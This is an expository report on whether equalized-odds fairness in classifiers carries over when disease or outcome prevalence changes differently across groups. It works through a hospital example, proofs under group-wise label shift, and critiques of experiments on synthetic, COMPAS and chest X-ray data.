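# Whether equal error rates across groups survive a change in population

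## Error rates by group, and how a population can change

Hospitals, lenders and courts use classifiers to decide who gets a closer review. These classifiers are programs that take information about a person, such as test results, age or payment history, and return a yes or a no. A classifier may make more mistakes about one group than another, and researchers have proposed several standards for comparing its mistakes across groups. One of the best known, equalized odds, requires the classifier to correctly identify the same share of true cases in every group, and to raise false alarms about the same share of non-cases in every group.

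A developer checks this standard on data from one population at one time, and populations change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a hospital that trained a disease model on 2019 data and tuned it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023, environmental factors had made the disease much more common in one demographic group, while the rate in another had stayed the same. Does the unchanged model still satisfy equalized odds?

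The answer depends less on how far the disease rate moved than on what else moved with it. Seeing why takes some definitions.

### Reading one table

Most classifiers first compute a score, a number for each person that is higher for people who are more likely to have the outcome. The hospital then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everyone whose score is at or above it. Take 1,000 patients from one group and suppose that the threshold produces these counts:

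| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of the group that has the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease whom it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. It equals one minus the specificity. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table.

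Two other quantities use both rows. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the classifier flags, which is 170 in 1,000, or 17%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 80 in 170, or about 47%. A flag is therefore wrong slightly more often than it is right, even though the classifier catches four in five sick patients. This is common when most of the people tested do not have the condition.

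Calibration is a property of the score before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among people given score s, a fraction s have the outcome. For example, 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be ill. The table is usually not enough to check this, because it records only whether each patient was flagged. It is enough if the score has only two values, one for flagged patients and one for everyone else. Such a score is calibrated on these patients if the first value is 80/170, or about 0.47, and the second is 20/830, or about 0.02.

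### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

The term equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y = 1 for a person who has the outcome and Y = 0 for one who does not, G for the person's group, and D = 1 if the classifier flags the person. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if, for any two groups a and b,

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

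With y = 1 the equation makes the TPRs equal, and with y = 0 it makes the FPRs equal. Equal opportunity is the weaker condition that requires only equal TPRs. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where Y = 1 means that a person repays and D = 1 means that the person gets the loan. Equal opportunity then gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It also suits a hospital where a flag leads to treatment. Where a flag leads to something unpleasant, such as detention, the people most wronged are those flagged by mistake, and equal opportunity does not limit how much the rate of those mistakes differs between groups.

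The main alternative to equalized odds at the time was demographic parity, which Fairlearn's guide for software developers, *Common fairness metrics*, describes as equal selection rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues objected that a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the selection rates match. They also objected that it rules out even a perfect classifier when the outcome is more common in one group. Equalized odds always permits a perfect classifier. A third standard, predictive parity, requires equal PPV across groups.

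Trained scores seldom have equal error rates across groups, so equal rates have to be imposed. The method in the 2016 paper keeps the trained score and adjusts only the thresholds. It plots each group's TPR against its FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, which gives the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity then needs only a suitable threshold for each group. Equalized odds is harder to reach because both rates must match, so every group has to be at the same point on the plot. If the curves do not cross anywhere useful, the method sets two thresholds in a group, flags everyone above the upper one, and flags people between the two at random with a fixed probability. The method can therefore do no better for all groups than it can for the group the score predicts worst.

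Meeting these standards can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues tested them on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from a loan only if the chance of no default exceeds 82%. Using one threshold for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Since equalizing error rates costs this lender about a fifth of its profit, it has a reason to care how long they stay equal.

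### One threshold or all of them

Equalized odds concerns the decisions a classifier makes at the thresholds in use. Separation is a stronger condition on the score: given the true label, the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group. Writing S for the score,

P(S ≥ t | Y = y, G = a) = P(S ≥ t | Y = y, G = b), for every threshold t and for both values of y.

If separation holds, any common threshold gives equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues use "equalized odds" for both the condition on scores and the condition on yes-or-no decisions. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) call the condition on scores "separation" and the condition on decisions "equalized odds". Using separate names is safer because a classifier can easily have one property without the other.

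*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives a small example in which two groups have equal error rates at one threshold but not at another. The first group has 40 people with the outcome and 10 without. The second has 10 with it and 40 without. The classifier flags everyone who has the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 others in the first group and 8 of the 40 others in the second. Both groups have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 20%, so equalized odds holds. A calibrated score gives flagged people 40/42, or about 0.95, in the first group and 10/18, or about 0.56, in the second. Everyone else gets zero. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the equal error rates. At a threshold of 0.7, the first group's rates are unchanged, but the classifier no longer flags anyone in the second group.

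Chen (2021) points out in the lecture notes *Algorithmic fairness* that, in general, a common threshold equalizes the odds only where the groups' ROC curves meet, which may be only at the ends, where the classifier flags everybody or nobody. Separation can fail even when the two curves coincide along their whole length. Hardt and colleagues construct a score for which both groups have the same curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. They then set a separate threshold for each group, which restores equalized odds for the decisions without changing the score.

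### The running example

In the hospital example, suppose the table above describes each of two groups, A and B, with 1,000 patients apiece. Each group has a prevalence of 10%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, which gives 80 true positives, 90 false positives and 20 missed cases. Equalized odds holds because the TPRs and FPRs are equal across the groups. Because the prevalences are also equal, so are the selection rates (17%) and the PPVs (47%). The model therefore also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity on the day of the test, and the hospital does not have to choose among the three standards.

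Some years later, the disease has spread in group B. Its prevalence there is now 30%, so 300 of every 1,000 patients in B are ill and 700 are not. In group A, 100 of every 1,000 are still ill and 900 are not.

The hospital built and tested the model on one population, called the source population, and now uses it on another, called the target population. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the hospital knows the true diagnoses for the source, but has only the patients' features (the information that goes into the model) and groups for the target. This is usually the case in practice, because diagnoses arrive late or cost money.

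How many of the 300 ill patients in B the model will catch depends on more than the new prevalence. Equalized odds is a property of a classifier and a population together, because Hardt and colleagues define it in terms of the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision. Part of that distribution has changed. Whether the error rates have changed too depends on what kind of patients the 300 are and how they compare with the previous 100.

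### Three ways for a population to change

Suppose first that there are more cases and that the cases look just as they used to. This is label shift: the prevalence changes, while the distribution of features given the label stays the same in the population as a whole. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays, of which 0.1% came from patients with pneumonia. In January the same model reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. The season has changed how many people are ill, but a pneumonia patient's X-ray looks in January much as it did in August. If p stands for the source and q for the target, with x for the features and y for the label, the assumption is

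q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y).

Medical writers often call label shift "prevalence shift", and statisticians often call it "prior probability shift". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats all three terms as synonyms. This report uses "ordinary label shift" to distinguish it from a version that takes account of groups.

Under group-wise label shift, prevalence can change by a different amount in each group, but the distribution of features given the label and the group stays the same. In symbols, q(x | y, g) = p(x | y, g), while q(y | g) may differ from p(y | g). Asiaee and Aryan call this group-conditional prior probability shift, and there is a short proof that equalized odds survives it. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a new contraceptive pill, which may change how common a condition is among women but not among men. They also mention new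 diagnostic criteria that fit one group better than the old ones did. That example fits the assumption less well, because the new criteria may include patients whom the old ones left out, and those patients may well look different on a scan. The clearest example is artificial. If a researcher deletes half of one group's positive cases at random from a dataset, the group's prevalence changes, but the distribution of features among its positive cases and among its negative cases does not.

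Group-wise label shift can hold when ordinary label shift does not. In the running example, with groups of equal size, B accounts for half of all ill patients in the source population (100 of 200) and three quarters of them in the target (300 of 400). Suppose that the disease tends to cause a rash in B and a cough in A. Rashes are then more common among ill patients in the target than in the source, so ordinary label shift fails, even though the symptoms within each group have not changed. An analyst who ignored groups would wrongly conclude that the disease itself had changed.

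Covariate shift works the other way round. The distribution of the features changes, and the chance of the outcome given the features stays the same:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x).

For example, a model might estimate the risk of heart disease from age and blood pressure in a town that young families are leaving. The patients get older on average. A 70-year-old with a given blood pressure is as likely to have heart disease as before, but 70-year-olds make up a larger share of the patients, so the prevalence goes up.

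The hospital can't tell from prevalence alone which kind of change caused the rise from 10% to 30% in group B. An exposure may have made more people ill without changing how the illness looks. Or B's patients may now be older, and the new cases may be of a kind that older people have. The error rates could differ between these two cases, because the proof for group-wise label shift does not cover the second.

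A common rule of thumb is to choose between label shift and covariate shift by the direction of causation. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), label shift is a reasonable assumption where the outcome causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift fits better where the features help to cause the outcome, as age and blood pressure do. The textbook adds that both can hold at once in degenerate cases, for instance when the features determine the label with certainty. The rule is useful but often gives no clear answer, because many medical models use age and smoking history, which come before the disease, along with cough and scan results, which come after it.

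The source data may not show which kind of shift to expect either. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds. In one, a feature depends on a person's group only through the outcome. In the other, a feature such as wealth depends on the group and directly determines the chance of the outcome. They chose the numbers so that the joint distribution of outcome, group and the best available scores is the same in both, to show that no test based on those quantities can tell an intuitively fair score from an unfair one. The example also applies to shifts. If the outcome became more common in one group, the first world would naturally undergo group-wise label shift and the second would undergo covariate shift, but an auditor with only source records of those quantities could not tell in advance which to expect.

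## Why the error rates of each group carry over

Suppose group B's 300 ill patients are the same mix of cases as the original 100. Of those 100, 50 had a clear pattern on their scans and scored 0.9, 30 had a faint pattern and a fever and scored 0.6, and 20 had only the faint pattern and scored 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 80 of them. The 300 divide into 150, 90 and 60, so the model flags 240, which is again 80%. The same holds for group B's patients without the disease. The model still flags 10% of them, which is now 70 of 700. Nothing has changed in group A, so equalized odds still holds.

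The prevalence did not enter into either percentage. The proof extends this reasoning to any fixed model and any mix of patients.

### The proof

Asiaee and Aryan assume group-wise label shift, q(x | y, g) = p(x | y, g), where p is the source distribution and q is the target distribution. From this they derive equalized odds in three steps. The function f turns a person's features X and group G into a score S = f(X, G).

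Begin with the scores. Fix a group g and a label y, and let C be any set of scores, such as all those from 0.5 up. A person's score lands in C exactly when the person's features are among the values x for which f(x, g) is in C. Adding up the probabilities of those values gives

q(S ∈ C | y, g) = Σ q(x | y, g) = Σ p(x | y, g) = p(S ∈ C | y, g),

where both sums run over the x with f(x, g) in C. The equality between the two sums is the assumption. The other two hold because f is the same function in both populations, so the same values of x count in each. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. Among people with the same label and group, then, scores have the same distribution as before.

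If C is the set of scores at or above a threshold t, the probability above is group g's TPR when y = 1 and its FPR when y = 0. Both rates are therefore the same in the target as in the source for any t.

It remains to compare groups. Suppose that equalized odds held in the source. For any groups a and b and either label,

q(D = 1 | y, a) = p(D = 1 | y, a) = p(D = 1 | y, b) = q(D = 1 | y, b).

The middle equality is equalized odds in the source, and the outer two hold because each group keeps its own error rates. Equalized odds therefore holds in the target.

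Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates (TPRs), which depend only on people with the outcome (y = 1). It therefore still holds in the target population if the distribution of features among these people stays the same within each group, even if it changes among people without the outcome. Differences between groups carry over for the same reason. If two groups' TPRs differed by five percentage points in the source population, they differ by five points in the target, however much the prevalences have changed.

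Parts of this argument predate the 2026 paper. Lipton and colleagues proved in 2018, without considering groups, that under ordinary label shift the outputs of a fixed function keep the same distribution given the label. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, stated the group-wise assumption, but they used it to estimate each group's new prevalence and pick a classifier to match. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, stated that label shift leaves violations of equalized odds unchanged. They then analyzed demographic parity, whose violations can change under label shift.

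### What may change and what must stay fixed

Prevalence may change by any amount in any group, even rising in one and falling in another. Asiaee and Aryan explicitly allow group sizes to change too. Group B could grow from half of the hospital's patients to nine tenths without affecting the proof, because every probability in it is conditional on the group. The only restriction is that each group in the source must include some people with the outcome and some without it, since a group with no cases, for example, has no TPR to carry over.

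The error rates carry over only if the model stays the same. If the hospital retrains it on recent patients, f becomes a different function, and the old error rates no longer apply.

The error rates carry over only if the threshold stays the same, but a hospital with limited staff may prefer to flag a fixed share of patients. In the source, flagging the top 17% of each group was equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. In the target, the top 17% of group B is 170 patients, but 300 patients in the group are ill. Even if every flag is correct, the TPR in B cannot exceed 57%, while in A it is still 80%. Equalized odds therefore fails, even though ill patients look the same as before.

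Input processing is also part of f. Suppose the software subtracts the average for that month's patients from each blood test result. As the disease spreads, the average rises, and an ill patient with the same blood result as before gets a lower score. Comparing every result with the 2019 average would avoid this problem. A change of units or a new way of filling in missing values can also distort the scores, even if nobody changes the model itself.

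### Separate thresholds, random decisions and ROC curves

The proof handles one group at a time, so each group can have its own threshold. The theorem therefore covers classifiers that use separate thresholds to reach equal opportunity, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues.

Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds sometimes also flags people at random. Asiaee and Aryan do not mention this case in their theorem, but the theorem extends to it easily. Hardt and colleagues require the decision to depend only on the score and group, possibly with added randomness. Let r(s, g) be the probability that the method flags a person in group g with score s. The group's TPR is then the average of r(S, g) over its members who have the outcome, and its FPR is the average over those who do not. As already proved, the scores within each of these two sets have the same distribution in both populations,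 so the averages are the same. For example, suppose 70% of ill patients score above the upper threshold and 20% score between the two thresholds, where the method flags half of them at random. The TPR is 70% + 10% = 80% before and after the shift.

This works because the random choice depends only on score and group. If a nurse decides which borderline patients to flag, the flag also depends on whatever the nurse notices. The hospital would then also need those things to be as common as before among patients with the same label and group, and the nurse to keep judging in the same way.

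Each group's error rates stay the same at every threshold, so its ROC curve does too, as does the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of how well a score ranks people. A group's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen member without it, counting ties as half. That chance does not depend on how many members have or lack the outcome. However, the AUC for all the hospital's patients together can change unless separation holds, because group B now supplies three quarters of the ill patients instead of half, which gives its scores more weight among the ill.

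### How much of the assumption is necessary

Equalized odds can carry over to a new population under a weaker assumption than group-wise label shift. The table lists four conditions from strongest to weakest, each implying the next.

| What stays the same | What carries over | How it can hold when the condition above fails |
|---|---|---|
| The features, given label and group | The error rates of every fixed model | |
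| The scores, given label and group | This model's error rates at every threshold, and each group's ROC curve and AUC | New cases have a fever where old ones had a cough, and the model adds the same amount for either |
| The share flagged at the threshold in use, given label and group | The TPR and FPR at that threshold | New cases score 0.7 where old ones scored 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5 |
| The gap between the groups' TPRs and the gap between their FPRs | Equalized odds, if it held before, though the rates themselves may move | A worse scanner lowers the TPR from 80% to 70% in both groups |

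Whether the features are stable depends only on the patients, so a doctor can argue that they are from knowledge of the disease, without knowing anything about the model. The stability of the scores also depends on the model. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) defines a similar condition for populations without groups, which assumes only that some function of the features keeps the same distribution given the label. If that function returns the features unchanged, the condition is ordinary label shift. Otherwise it is weaker, as *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) confirms. Applying it within each group, with the score as the function, gives the condition in the second row of the table.

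Tachet des Combes and colleagues also point out that any constant function satisfies their definition. A model that gives everybody a score of 0.4 has stable scores but is useless. A classifier can likewise satisfy equalized odds by flagging nobody. So a hospital that learns its error rates will carry over still has to check whether they are good enough.

It is a weak condition that error rates change by the same amount in both groups, but it does little to predict whether equalized odds will hold in the target. If equalized odds held in the source, assuming equal changes is the same as assuming equalized odds in the target. The hospital needs some reason to expect that a change will affect both groups alike. With the worse scanner, it would have to know whether the disease shows up in equally fine detail in both groups. If B's patients tend to have smaller lesions, the loss of sharpness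 will increase errors more in B.

The result is also roughly right when the assumption holds only approximately. Suppose that 15 of B's 300 ill patients, or 5%, have a form of the disease that the hospital never saw in the source, and the other 285 have the same mix of forms as before. The model catches 228 of the 285 and between none and all of the 15, so the TPR is between 76% and 81%. In general, if a fraction e of a group's cases are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the TPR cannot change by more than e. The same limit applies to the FPR, where e is the fraction of people without the disease who are of a new kind.

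### Stability given the label alone is not enough

Equalized odds can fail in a new population even when ill patients as a whole look the same as before, so the check has to be made within each group. In a variant of the example, 200 patients are ill, half of them in A and half in B, and the model catches 80% in each group. Later 600 patients are ill, still split evenly, but the model catches 90% of those in A and 70% of those in B. That makes 270 and 210 patients, or 480 of 600. The pooled TPR is still 80%, but the groups' rates now differ by 20 percentage points.

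Ordinary label shift can hold exactly while this happens. Suppose the model uses a single feature, a scan that is either positive or negative, and flags the positives. The share of all ill patients with a positive scan is 80% both before and after the population changes, so the distribution of the feature given the label stays the same in the population as a whole. But the positive scans now divide differently between A and B, which an auditor who looked only at pooled error rates would miss.

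Chen and colleagues include the group in their definition of label shift, and under that definition their statement about equalized odds is correct. But the one-line reason they give for it omits the group. They argue from features that are stable given the label, which establishes only that the pooled error rates are stable.

### When ordinary label shift is enough

Ordinary label shift does protect equalized odds if group membership is one of the features. The assumption is then

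q(x, g | y) = p(x, g | y),

where x now stands for the other features. Summing over x gives q(g | y) = p(g | y), so each group makes up the same share of the cases as before, and the same share of the non-cases. Dividing the first equation by the second gives q(x | y, g) = p(x | y, g), which is group-wise label shift, and the proof applies.

This version of the assumption is much more restrictive, though. The odds of the outcome in a group are its prevalence divided by one minus its prevalence, and Bayes' rule gives

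q(Y = 1 | g) / q(Y = 0 | g) = [q(g | Y = 1) / q(g | Y = 0)] × [q(Y = 1) / q(Y = 0)].

The first bracketed ratio is the same as in the source, because each group's share of the cases and of the non-cases has not changed. The second is the odds of the outcome in the whole population, which can change but do not depend on the group. Ordinary label shift therefore multiplies every group's odds by the same factor.

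The hospital's data do not fit ordinary label shift. The odds in group A stayed at 1:9, a factor of 1, while the odds in group B rose from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Overall prevalence doubled from 10% to 20%, and under ordinary label shift both groups would have ended up at 20%.

Multiplying the odds in every group by a common factor can raise prevalence by a different number of percentage points in each group, and it also restricts group sizes. Suppose the groups are equally large and start at 10% and 30%, for an overall prevalence of 20%, which then rises to 40%. The overall odds go from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. Prevalence has to reach about 23% in the first group and 53% in the second. The second group's share of the population also has to grow from 50% to about 56%, because that group accounts for most of the cases and cases have become more common. An epidemic seems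 unlikely to change who comes to the hospital in this way. The pattern is more plausible when a researcher creates the shift by sampling cases more heavily than non-cases, without regard to group.

The group-wise assumption is a special case of a more general one. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) assumes that the chance of the label given some of the features, called z, can change, while the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and z. If z is the group, this is group-wise label shift.

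### Tests of the theorem

Asiaee and Aryan checked their theorem on artificial data. They drew two features for each person from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre depended on the person's label and group. In the source, the prevalences of the two groups were 30% and 50%. In the target, they ranged from 10% and 70% at one extreme to 70% and 10% at the other. They measured departure from equalized odds as the absolute difference between the groups' TPRs plus the absolute difference between their FPRs. This gap stayed at about 0.03 ± 0.02 at every size of shift, while the difference between the groups' selection rates grew to more than 0.2.

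In the experiment, the centres and spread of the distributions stayed fixed while the prevalences varied, so the data satisfied group-wise label shift by construction. Under that shift, the theorem guarantees that the true gap is constant. Only a programming mistake or too small a sample could have produced a different result. The experiment confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how real populations change.

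The 0.03 may not reflect a real difference between the groups either. An absolute difference is never negative, so random error in the measured rates keeps the average measured gap above zero even when the true rates are equal. For example, a TPR of 80% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of four percentage points.

The paper's work with real data does not test the assumption either. The February 2026 version describes three datasets. One is Adult, which covers about 48,000 people, with income as the outcome and men and women as the groups. Asiaee and Aryan resampled it within each combination of gender and income to get the prevalences they wanted, which again builds in the assumption. They used it mainly to try out an algorithm for resetting thresholds, and they report accuracy and differences in selection rates but no equalized odds gap. They also describe splits of the COMPAS data,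 which concern a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which covers how much health care Americans use. They report no results for either.

The COMPAS split would have been a doubtful test in any case. It follows Biswas and Mukherjee, who trained on defendants screened in 2013 and tested on those screened in 2014. Between the two years, the share who reoffended rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among black defendants. This jump is largely explained by a mistake in the underlying file, which Barenstein (2019) traced in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's journalists, who compiled the file, had two years of follow-up only for people screened by 1 April 2014. They dropped later defendants who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The share of reoffenders in the file therefore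 rises from 35% in the quarter before that date to 99% in the quarter after it. In Biswas and Mukherjee's version of MEPS, the prevalence barely moved between 2015 and 2016, staying at 25.3% in one group and falling from 12.4% to 11.7% in the other.

ProPublica's mistake does allow a small accidental test of its own. Barenstein removed everyone screened after the cut-off and recalculated the error rates, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a flag. The published file has the same non-reoffenders as the corrected one plus 998 extra reoffenders, so it amounts to a population in which reoffending is more common. These are the rates that follow from Barenstein's counts for the two largest groups:

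| | Black defendants, corrected file | Black defendants, published file | White defendants, corrected file | White defendants, published file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 42.8% | 51.4% | 30.2% | 39.4% |
| TPR | 72.1% | 72.0% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

COMPAS was about equally far from equalized odds in both files, with a large gap between the TPRs of 21 points in the corrected file and 20 in the published one. Each group's FPR had to be the same in both files, because the people without the outcome are the same. The TPRs could have changed, because the extra reoffenders had less than two years in which to reoffend, and people who reoffend quickly might well have had higher scores than the rest. But 62% of the extra reoffenders had a medium or high score, against 63% of the others. So a real score kept nearly the same error rates in each group while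 the odds of the outcome rose by a factor of 1.41 in one group and 1.50 in the other. However, the extra cases came from a data-processing mistake that selected people by date, and the causes of a real rise in reoffending could also change what kind of people reoffend.

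## How equal error rates protect overall performance when group sizes change

A hospital may track one figure across all its patients, such as the share of ill patients the model flags (the pooled TPR). Under group-wise label shift, each group's TPR stays the same, but the pooled TPR can change because the ill patients may come from a different mix of groups. If the groups' TPRs are equal, the pooled TPR stays the same whatever the mix.

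### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Number the groups 0 and 1, and let q0 and q1 be their TPRs. Let π be group 1's share of all the people who have the outcome. The pooled TPR is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases:

pooled TPR = (1 − π) q0 + π q1 = q0 + π(q1 − q0).

Suppose the model catches 90% of ill patients in group 0 and 70% in group 1. If 200 of 1,000 ill patients belong to group 1, the model catches 720 + 140 = 860 of them, or 86%. If group 1 later accounts for 600 of the 1,000, the model catches 360 + 420 = 780, or 78%. The pooled TPR drops by eight points, which is the 20-point gap times the 0.4 change in π. An auditor who saw only the pooled rate might order the hospital to retrain the model, even though it works as well as before in each group. If both TPRs were 80%, the pooled TPR would be 80% for every π.

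The pooled FPR follows the same formula, with π replaced by group 1's share of the people without the outcome. These two shares can move in opposite directions. In the running example, group B's share of the patients with the disease rises from 50% to 75%, while its share of the patients without it falls from 50% to about 44%. Because equalized odds holds, the pooled TPR is still 80% (320 of 400) and the pooled FPR is still 10% (160 of 1,600). If group B had instead tripled in size at an unchanged prevalence, its share of both sets of patients would have risen to 75%, and the pooled rates would still have stayed the same.

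### Fairness defined as stability

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) turn this property into a definition of fairness in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. Given a set of permitted changes to the population, they call a fixed classifier ε-stable if no permitted change moves its predictions by more than ε on a chosen measure of distance. Different sets of changes give different fairness standards.

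For equal opportunity, the permitted changes set π to any value, but leave the overall prevalence and the distribution of features given label and group as they were. Taturyan and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity if and only if its pooled TPR is the same for every π. One direction follows from putting q1 = q0 in the formula. For the other, take two different shares, π and π′. If they give the same pooled TPR, then

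(π − π′)(q1 − q0) = 0,

and since π and π′ differ, q1 must equal q0. The pooled TPR changes most between a population whose cases all belong to group 0 and one whose cases all belong to group 1, and that change is |q1 − q0|. The usual measure of unfairness is therefore also the most that a new mix of groups can do to the pooled TPR.

The extension to equalized odds lets group 1's share of the cases and its share of the non-cases vary separately. Equalized odds holds if and only if the pooled true positive rate does not depend on group 1's share of the cases and the pooled false positive rate does not depend on its share of the non-cases. A similar result holds for demographic parity when the groups' sizes change but everything within each group, including prevalence, stays the same. Under those changes, demographic parity is equivalent to a constant selection rate for the whole population.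 If prevalence changes within a group, demographic parity does not guarantee a constant selection rate.

A constant rate may still be a poor one, so Taturyan and colleagues train their classifiers to keep the pooled rate close to a target t. They penalize its average squared distance from t over a range of values of π, which for equal opportunity splits into two parts:

average of (pooled TPR − t)² = (q1 − q0)² × variance of π + (average pooled TPR − t)².

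Closing the gap between the groups removes only the first part.

### The same argument for a model's average loss

Makar and D'Amour had already proved a similar result in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (2022). Their result is about risk, a model's average loss over a population. They use the logistic loss, a penalty on each prediction that grows as the score moves away from the true label.

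Their argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. Neither causes the other, but they may be correlated, for example because of where the data come from. Pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X*, such as shadows on the lungs. Among patients with the same diagnosis, X* does not depend on sex. X* can also be computed from the image, though the developer need not know how.

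The target populations may have any share of women among the patients with pneumonia and any share among those without it, but the overall prevalence stays the same. By the graph, so does the distribution of X-rays given diagnosis and sex. This is group-wise label shift with one extra restriction. Write π_y for group 1's share of the people with label y, and R_gy for the average loss among people in group g with label y. The risk is

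R = Σ P(Y = y) [(1 − π_y) R_0y + π_y R_1y],

where the sum runs over y = 0 and y = 1. The values R_gy are the same in every target population, because the features and the model are. If separation holds in the source, scores have the same distribution in both groups given the label, so R_0y = R_1y. The bracket then has the same value for every π_y, and the risk cannot change. Overall prevalence has to stay fixed because P(Y = y) is still in the formula.

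If the loss counts wrong decisions, equalized odds is sufficient for constant risk, and it is also necessary because π_0 and π_1 can vary separately. For a loss on scores, separation is sufficient but not necessary, because two groups can have the same average loss with different score distributions.

Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best model with constant risk satisfies separation. That model is E[Y | X*], the chance of pneumonia given the lung features alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, X* has the same distribution in both sexes, so the model satisfies separation and its risk is constant. In a population where pneumonia is equally common in men and women, sex gives no information about the diagnosis, and no model has lower risk than E[Y | X*]. A model with a lower constant risk would have lower risk in that population too, which is impossible.

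This proof requires the disease to look alike in both groups. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms as an exception, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Separation would still keep the risk constant here, as long as each age group's recordings stayed the same given the diagnosis, but a different model might be the best of those with constant risk.

A model that satisfies separation is usually not the most accurate one on the source population. Where sex and pneumonia are correlated, a model can gain accuracy by using signs of sex in the image, but it loses that advantage when the correlation changes. A hospital may be able to avoid this trade-off by adapting the model to its own population. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) also assume that the distribution of features given label and group is stable. They use unlabelled target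 data to estimate how common each combination of label and group has become, then adjust the model's outputs to match. On chest X-rays, their adapted models outperformed models with constant performance, while an unadapted model got worse as the correlation moved further from its source value. They acknowledge that some rules on equal treatment forbid using group information in this way.

Demographic parity conflicts with the best constant-risk model whenever prevalence differs between groups. Suppose the model gives an average score of 0.7 to people with pneumonia and 0.2 to people without it, in both groups. A group with 10% prevalence then has an average score of 0.25, and a group with 30% prevalence has 0.35. Makar and D'Amour prove that this conflict arises whenever the model's average score depends on the diagnosis, as it must for the model to be useful.

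### Pneumonia and sex in chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested these results in 2022 on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormal finding, and set aside 30% for testing. They then removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 30% of the patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. As a result, about 79% of the women and fewer than 5% of the men had pneumonia, which made sex a strong predictor of the disease.

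The experiment used six test populations, each with a pneumonia prevalence of 30%. The share of women among the pneumonia patients, and of men among the healthy people, ranged from 10% to 95%. The models were four versions of DenseNet-121, an image network from 2017. Three were trained with a penalty for differences between men and women in the features the network learned.

| Where the penalty compared men and women | Result across the test populations |
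|---|---|
| No penalty | Highest AUC on data like the training data, with a rapid fall as the correlation weakened or reversed |
| Within each diagnosis, which targets separation | Still some reliance on sex, though less than with no penalty |
| After reweighting patients so that sex and diagnosis were unrelated, which targets constant risk | Lower AUC than the two versions above on data like the training data, but higher on the least similar data |
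| Among all patients, which targets demographic parity | Reliance on sex in the opposite direction |

Models whose average scores for men and women were closer within each diagnosis also had a smaller spread between their highest and lowest loss across the six populations. Closeness to demographic parity did not predict a small spread. The reweighted penalty produced fairer models than the penalty aimed directly at separation, and their loss varied less across populations. Makar and D'Amour attribute this partly to sample size. The network learned from 64 images at a time, and the direct penalty had to split each batch by diagnosis. An average batch would have contained only about two men with pneumonia.

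The experiment shows that a network trained in the ordinary way can rely heavily on patients' sex, and that a penalty can reduce this reliance. But the researchers made all six populations by sampling from one collection, so the experiment is not evidence that X-rays for a given diagnosis and sex stay the same when a real hospital's patients change.

### A real change in the mix of groups

Both proofs assume that the distribution of features given label and group stays the same, so neither is evidence that it does. Most of the experiments by Taturyan and colleagues also build in this assumption. For Adult and COMPAS, they simulated new populations by giving one group's records more weight, which forces the pooled rate to follow a straight line.

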